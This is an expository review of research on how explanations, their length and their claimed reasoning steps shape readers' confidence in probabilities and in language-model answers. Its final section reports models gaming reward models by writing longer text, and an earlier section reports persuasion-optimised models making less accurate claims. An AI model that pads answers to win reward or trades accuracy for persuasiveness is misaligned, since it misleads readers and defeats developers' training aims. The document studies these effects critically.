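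In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) replied to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of the chance that future doctors could revive a person frozen after death. Kaufman had listed everything that would have to go right. He points out that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he had wanted the answer to be high enough for him to sign up. He accepts that it's hard to imagine several surprising successes and then revise everything else accordingly. He also admits that his original version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

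Kaufman defends estimates by stages in general because they make people think through each step. He points to businesses that predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step on the way, and thinks this works much better than guessing the total. A business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its rates are conditional and its estimates avoid Yudkowsky's main objection. Nobody could count how many candidates like Trump had passed the first four stages, so Silver had to imagine it.

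Yudkowsky advises against estimating by stages altogether. This goes too far, because Bar-Hillel's bettors would have done better by multiplying the probabilities. Such estimates are safest when the rates come from people or cases that reached each stage, and least safe when someone has to invent all the numbers for a single event.

People's failure to multiply may also be partly reasonable. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, considers Yudkowsky's point relevant to why people seem to overestimate the probability of chains of independent events. In everyday life, success at one step is often a good sign for the next. Someone used to this might judge a candidate's chances sensibly but misjudge the chances of drawing certain marbles, because the draws are independent.

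### What an added step does to an explanation

An explanation can therefore change a reader's belief just by including another true step, even if the step adds no new evidence. For example, an explanation of the forecast that the meeting is 61% likely might describe the report, the light and Ana, and give 80% for each link. Readers who treat the likeliest states as facts will think the meeting is 80% likely. Those who multiply the three figures will get 51%, because they count only the case in which every link holds. If the explanation also gives the 61%, some readers may lower it because they mistake the steps for an additional source of doubt.

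Printing the probability reached after each step (80%, 68%, 61%) would help more than printing the strength of each link, because readers would not have to combine the links themselves. Factor arguments do something like this in words. When the overall figure comes from counting cases, as with the drug, the explanation should give that figure before the mechanism and state that the figure already takes the mechanism into account. It would be easy to test whether this statement removes the weakening effect. Researchers could give people the same data and mechanism with and without it.

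It may be better for people to judge the separate steps and for a program to combine them. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin), people assessed the same trial evidence in several equivalent ways. One chain of inference went from a witness's statement that the defendant's car was at the scene, to the car's being there, to the defendant's being there, to his guilt. When people combined a large amount of evidence in their heads, they sometimes counted redundant testimony twice or treated contradictory testimony as if it supported the same side. These inconsistencies disappeared when they judged the fine details of the same evidence. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, but a program can combine them without adding mistakes.

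Johnson and Halpin tested a multistage model with more than 20 intelligence officers, who received 50 messages about a foreign unit near a border and judged whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some officers judged how each message bore on the unit's position, and the computer worked out in two further steps what this implied about the unit's plans. Others judged directly how each message bore on the plans. The officers who used the multistage model gave a higher probability to what the unit actually did and identified it earlier.

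However, the researchers supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps themselves, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the comparison. The exercise also had only one outcome, so an officer who was overconfident in the right answer would have scored better than one who gave it the probability that the messages justified.

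## How the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence

An explanation can get longer without adding a reasoning step. A writer could expand "Your test is positive, but the infection is rare, so you have a 17% chance of carrying it" into a full paragraph with the same evidence and conclusion. The extra text could affect how good the explanation seems, how confident readers are in the answer, whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and whether they can predict what the system would conclude in another case. These outcomes need separate tests, because text that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

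### The model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from its explanations. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For short-answer trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the explanation but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

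The researchers used two measures. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap" are the differences between the model's and people's results on each measure.

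Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It is 90% confident in ten of its answers, and nine of those are right. It is 50% confident in the other ten, and five of those are right. Three imaginary readers also rate the answers (ties count as half in the last column):

| | Confidence in the first ten | Confidence in the other ten | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 0.74 |
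| Ana, who believes every explanation | 90% | 90% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Ben, who knows only that 70% are right | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Cleo, who notices doubt but is too trusting | 99% | 80% | 19.5 points | 0.74 |

Ben has no calibration gap, but he is no better than Ana at picking out the wrong answers. Cleo picks them out as well as the model does, although her confidence is much too high.

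Real readers were most like Ana. With the models' ordinary explanations, the 122 participants averaged discrimination scores of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models scored 0.75 to 0.78. The participants were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they were overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

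### Nine words or a hundred

In a second set of experiments, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw only one version of each question, and the researchers balanced the versions across participants.

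People were more confident in the answers when the explanations were longer. The results were 25 times more probable if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they affected it equally, so this evidence is about as strong as the clinic's positive test. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence compared with the nine-word version was even stronger.

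The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one. People were also less confident with the nine-word version, which was an advantage where they were already overconfident.

By Bayes' rule, a longer explanation should raise a reader's confidence only if right answers tend to get longer explanations than wrong ones. The researchers requested every length for every question, so right and wrong answers were about equally likely to have long explanations (a likelihood ratio of about 1). But readers could not know this, and outside the experiment they may have seen many wrong answers that were short and careless.

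The long explanations in the experiment contained more reasons as well as more words, so people may have responded to the reasons. The expression of doubt sometimes changed too. In the published example, about two carts that collide and stick together, the short low-confidence version begins "I am not sure", while the long one contains "not completely sure" and ends by confirming the answer. A cleaner test would keep the reasons and the statement of doubt the same and add only repetition or background.

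The wording of the doubt strongly affected readers' confidence at every length, and Steyvers and colleagues used this to estimate what better wording could achieve. They kept only the responses in which the stated confidence matched the model's own, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Both gaps were smaller for these responses than for ordinary explanations. This is promising, but nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. People's own answers also did not become more accurate, because someone who rightly doubts an answer may still not know a better one.

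### More arguments and weaker arguments

Psychologists found a similar effect long before language models. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared messages containing three arguments with ones containing nine. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that people who seemed to be using rules of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. People may have learned that "length implies strength" if the strong messages they have encountered were usually longer.

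Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the quality of the arguments mattered most when an issue affected readers personally, and the expertise of the source mattered most when it didn't. A patient reading about her own test result is therefore likely to pay more attention to the reasons than somebody paid to rate trivia answers. But that attention only helps if she knows enough to judge the reasons, and most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lacked expertise in the subjects they were asked about.

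In deciding what counted as a good argument, Petty and Cacioppo also did not separate how desirable a policy's effects would be from how probable they were, as Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken point out in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*. An argument could therefore seem strong because it promised something attractive. Only the effects' probability matters when the goal is to explain a probability.

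Adding material to an explanation can also make it less convincing. In the "dilution effect", which Richard Nisbett and colleagues named in 1981, irrelevant information makes people respond less to relevant information. Suppose the clinic's explanation mentions a minor symptom, worth 1 deciban, as well as the positive test, worth 13. These add up to 14 decibans, which raises the probability of infection from 17% to 20%. A reader who averages them will use 7 decibans and arrive at only 5%, although both items are evidence *for* infection. This is another reason to print a running total, or to leave weak evidence out.

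A longer list of arguments is more convincing to readers who count them, but less convincing to readers who average their strength if the added arguments are weak. The length of an added sentence is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe raises the worry that spelling out the support for a claim opens the argument to scrutiny, which is good for debate but might make the argument less persuasive. The worry seems unfounded when it comes to stating the claim itself. According to *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010), O'Keefe's 2002 meta-analysis of 35 comparisons found that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusions more explicitly.

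### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied the amount of information in a message rather than its length. In three experiments with almost 77,000 participants, language models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide facts and evidence, but fewer than ten when given other instructions.

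Across the eight persuasion strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The strategies also differed in other ways, such as whether the model told stories or appealed to moral values, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference.

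The researchers assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate, so more claims did not mean better information. For example, if a model went from making ten claims that were 90% accurate to 25 that were 80% accurate, a reader would have five false claims to find instead of one, among 20 true claims instead of nine. When explaining a probability, a few claims that a reader can check are probably more useful than a long list that she can't.

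### Relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions that people and AI systems make together. Reliance is what people do with an answer, so it differs from confidence, which is an attitude.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary model, half of them wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last row is the average of people's accuracy on the questions that the model got right and those it got wrong:

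| | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Answer and sources | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the justification for wrong answers (1–7) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| People's overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

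Explanations made people more confident and more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They nearly doubled the ratings for wrong answers. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations raised people's agreement with the model's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by less than five, so they made people less accurate when the model was wrong but more accurate overall. If these rates held for other models, explanations would improve accuracy whenever more than about 30% of the answers were right. People were more accurate with sources alone than with an explanation alone, and this would remain true as long as fewer than about 75% of the answers were right. However, people who clicked on a source spent about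 twice as long on the question.

An explanation can also give readers the information they need to reject it. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. A shorter explanation without the population figures would have hidden the mistake. However, the comparison covered only three contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not created the contradictions deliberately.

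### Summaries and full reasoning traces

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared summaries and full chains of thought with explanations that a model wrote after the answer. They gave high-school graduates hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, which most could not solve, and paid a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. There were 25 people in each group, and half of the answers were wrong:

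| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Rated helpful for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more right answers with the full chain than with no explanation, and accepted wrong answers equally often. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that full chains persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The one-sided argument fits that description better, because it was rated the most helpful and led people to accept the most wrong answers.

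The two-sided version is the most promising. People who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, and they judged as many answers correctly as those who saw the full chain. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The results also show no simple effect of length. The summary was much easier to read than the full chain but led to slightly fewer correct judgements, and the content of the two-sided text probably mattered more than its length.

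Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to find deliberately inserted errors in short pieces of reasoning. People liked best the format that set out a plan before solving the problem, but they found the faulty step in it 57% of the time, compared with 95.5% in a plain step-by-step chain. They also wrongly reported an error in 19% of the correct texts with a plan, compared with 8% of the plain ones.

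Those false alarms are consistent with five of 26 cases for the plans and two of 26 for the plain chains, so the second difference is weak evidence. The study also did not control for length. Answers without step-by-step reasoning had a success rate of only 60%, which suggests that readers need enough steps to check, though extra structure around the steps may not help them.

Readers are especially bad at noticing what a text leaves out, which is a particular risk with summaries. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed chains of reasoning, and those who trusted a chain more tended to detect fewer of its errors. Participants missed the error and still relied heavily on the reasoning in 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of the cases with a contradiction.

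### Whether longer text helps people predict the system

None of these experiments asked people to predict what the model would answer if the question changed. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, which measures whether they felt they understood. People rated the one-sided argument highest, although another model had written it afterwards without seeing the first model's reasoning.

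The closest evidence comes from a study of explanations of Bayesian networks by Nyberg and colleagues. They included a few questions about findings that the explanation had not mentioned, but did not compare long and short versions of the same text. Researchers could easily do so with the clinic example by giving one group a two-sentence explanation of the 17% and another a full page, then asking both what the figure would be if 10% of visitors were carriers. If the longer text raised readers' confidence but not the number of correct predictions, it would have convinced them more without improving their understanding.

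### Why language models write so much

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write explanations that are more convincing than they should be partly because of how developers train them. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they like better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the language model to get high scores from it. If people tend to choose the longer response, the language model can raise its score by writing more.

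In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants pairs of responses that differed in objective quality. Many preferred the lower-quality response when it was clearer, more detailed or more practical.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models get high scores without doing what their developers wanted, reports that they most often do this by exploiting style, especially length. It also reports that the bias persists across training methods and affects reward models that score individual steps of reasoning. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), earlier research found that models often use more words than necessary even when the user asks them to be concise. On trivial problems, they write unnecessary calculations that often introduce errors.

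But not every reward model now favours long text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between a right and a wrong solution to maths problems. DeBERTa chose the right solution 84% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 50% of the time when it was the shorter one. The other four did better when the right solution was shorter. AllenAI's model scored 81% in that case and 56% when the right solution was longer. A correction for length raised the 56% to 75.5%, but it left DeBERTa slightly below 50% in both cases, which suggests that DeBERTa's scores for these solutions had depended on little except length.

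Developers can also change the reward used in training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary preference training doubled the average response of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. A reward that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary for a high score. Another language model scores the responses, so the test doesn't show whether people understand the shorter ones as well.
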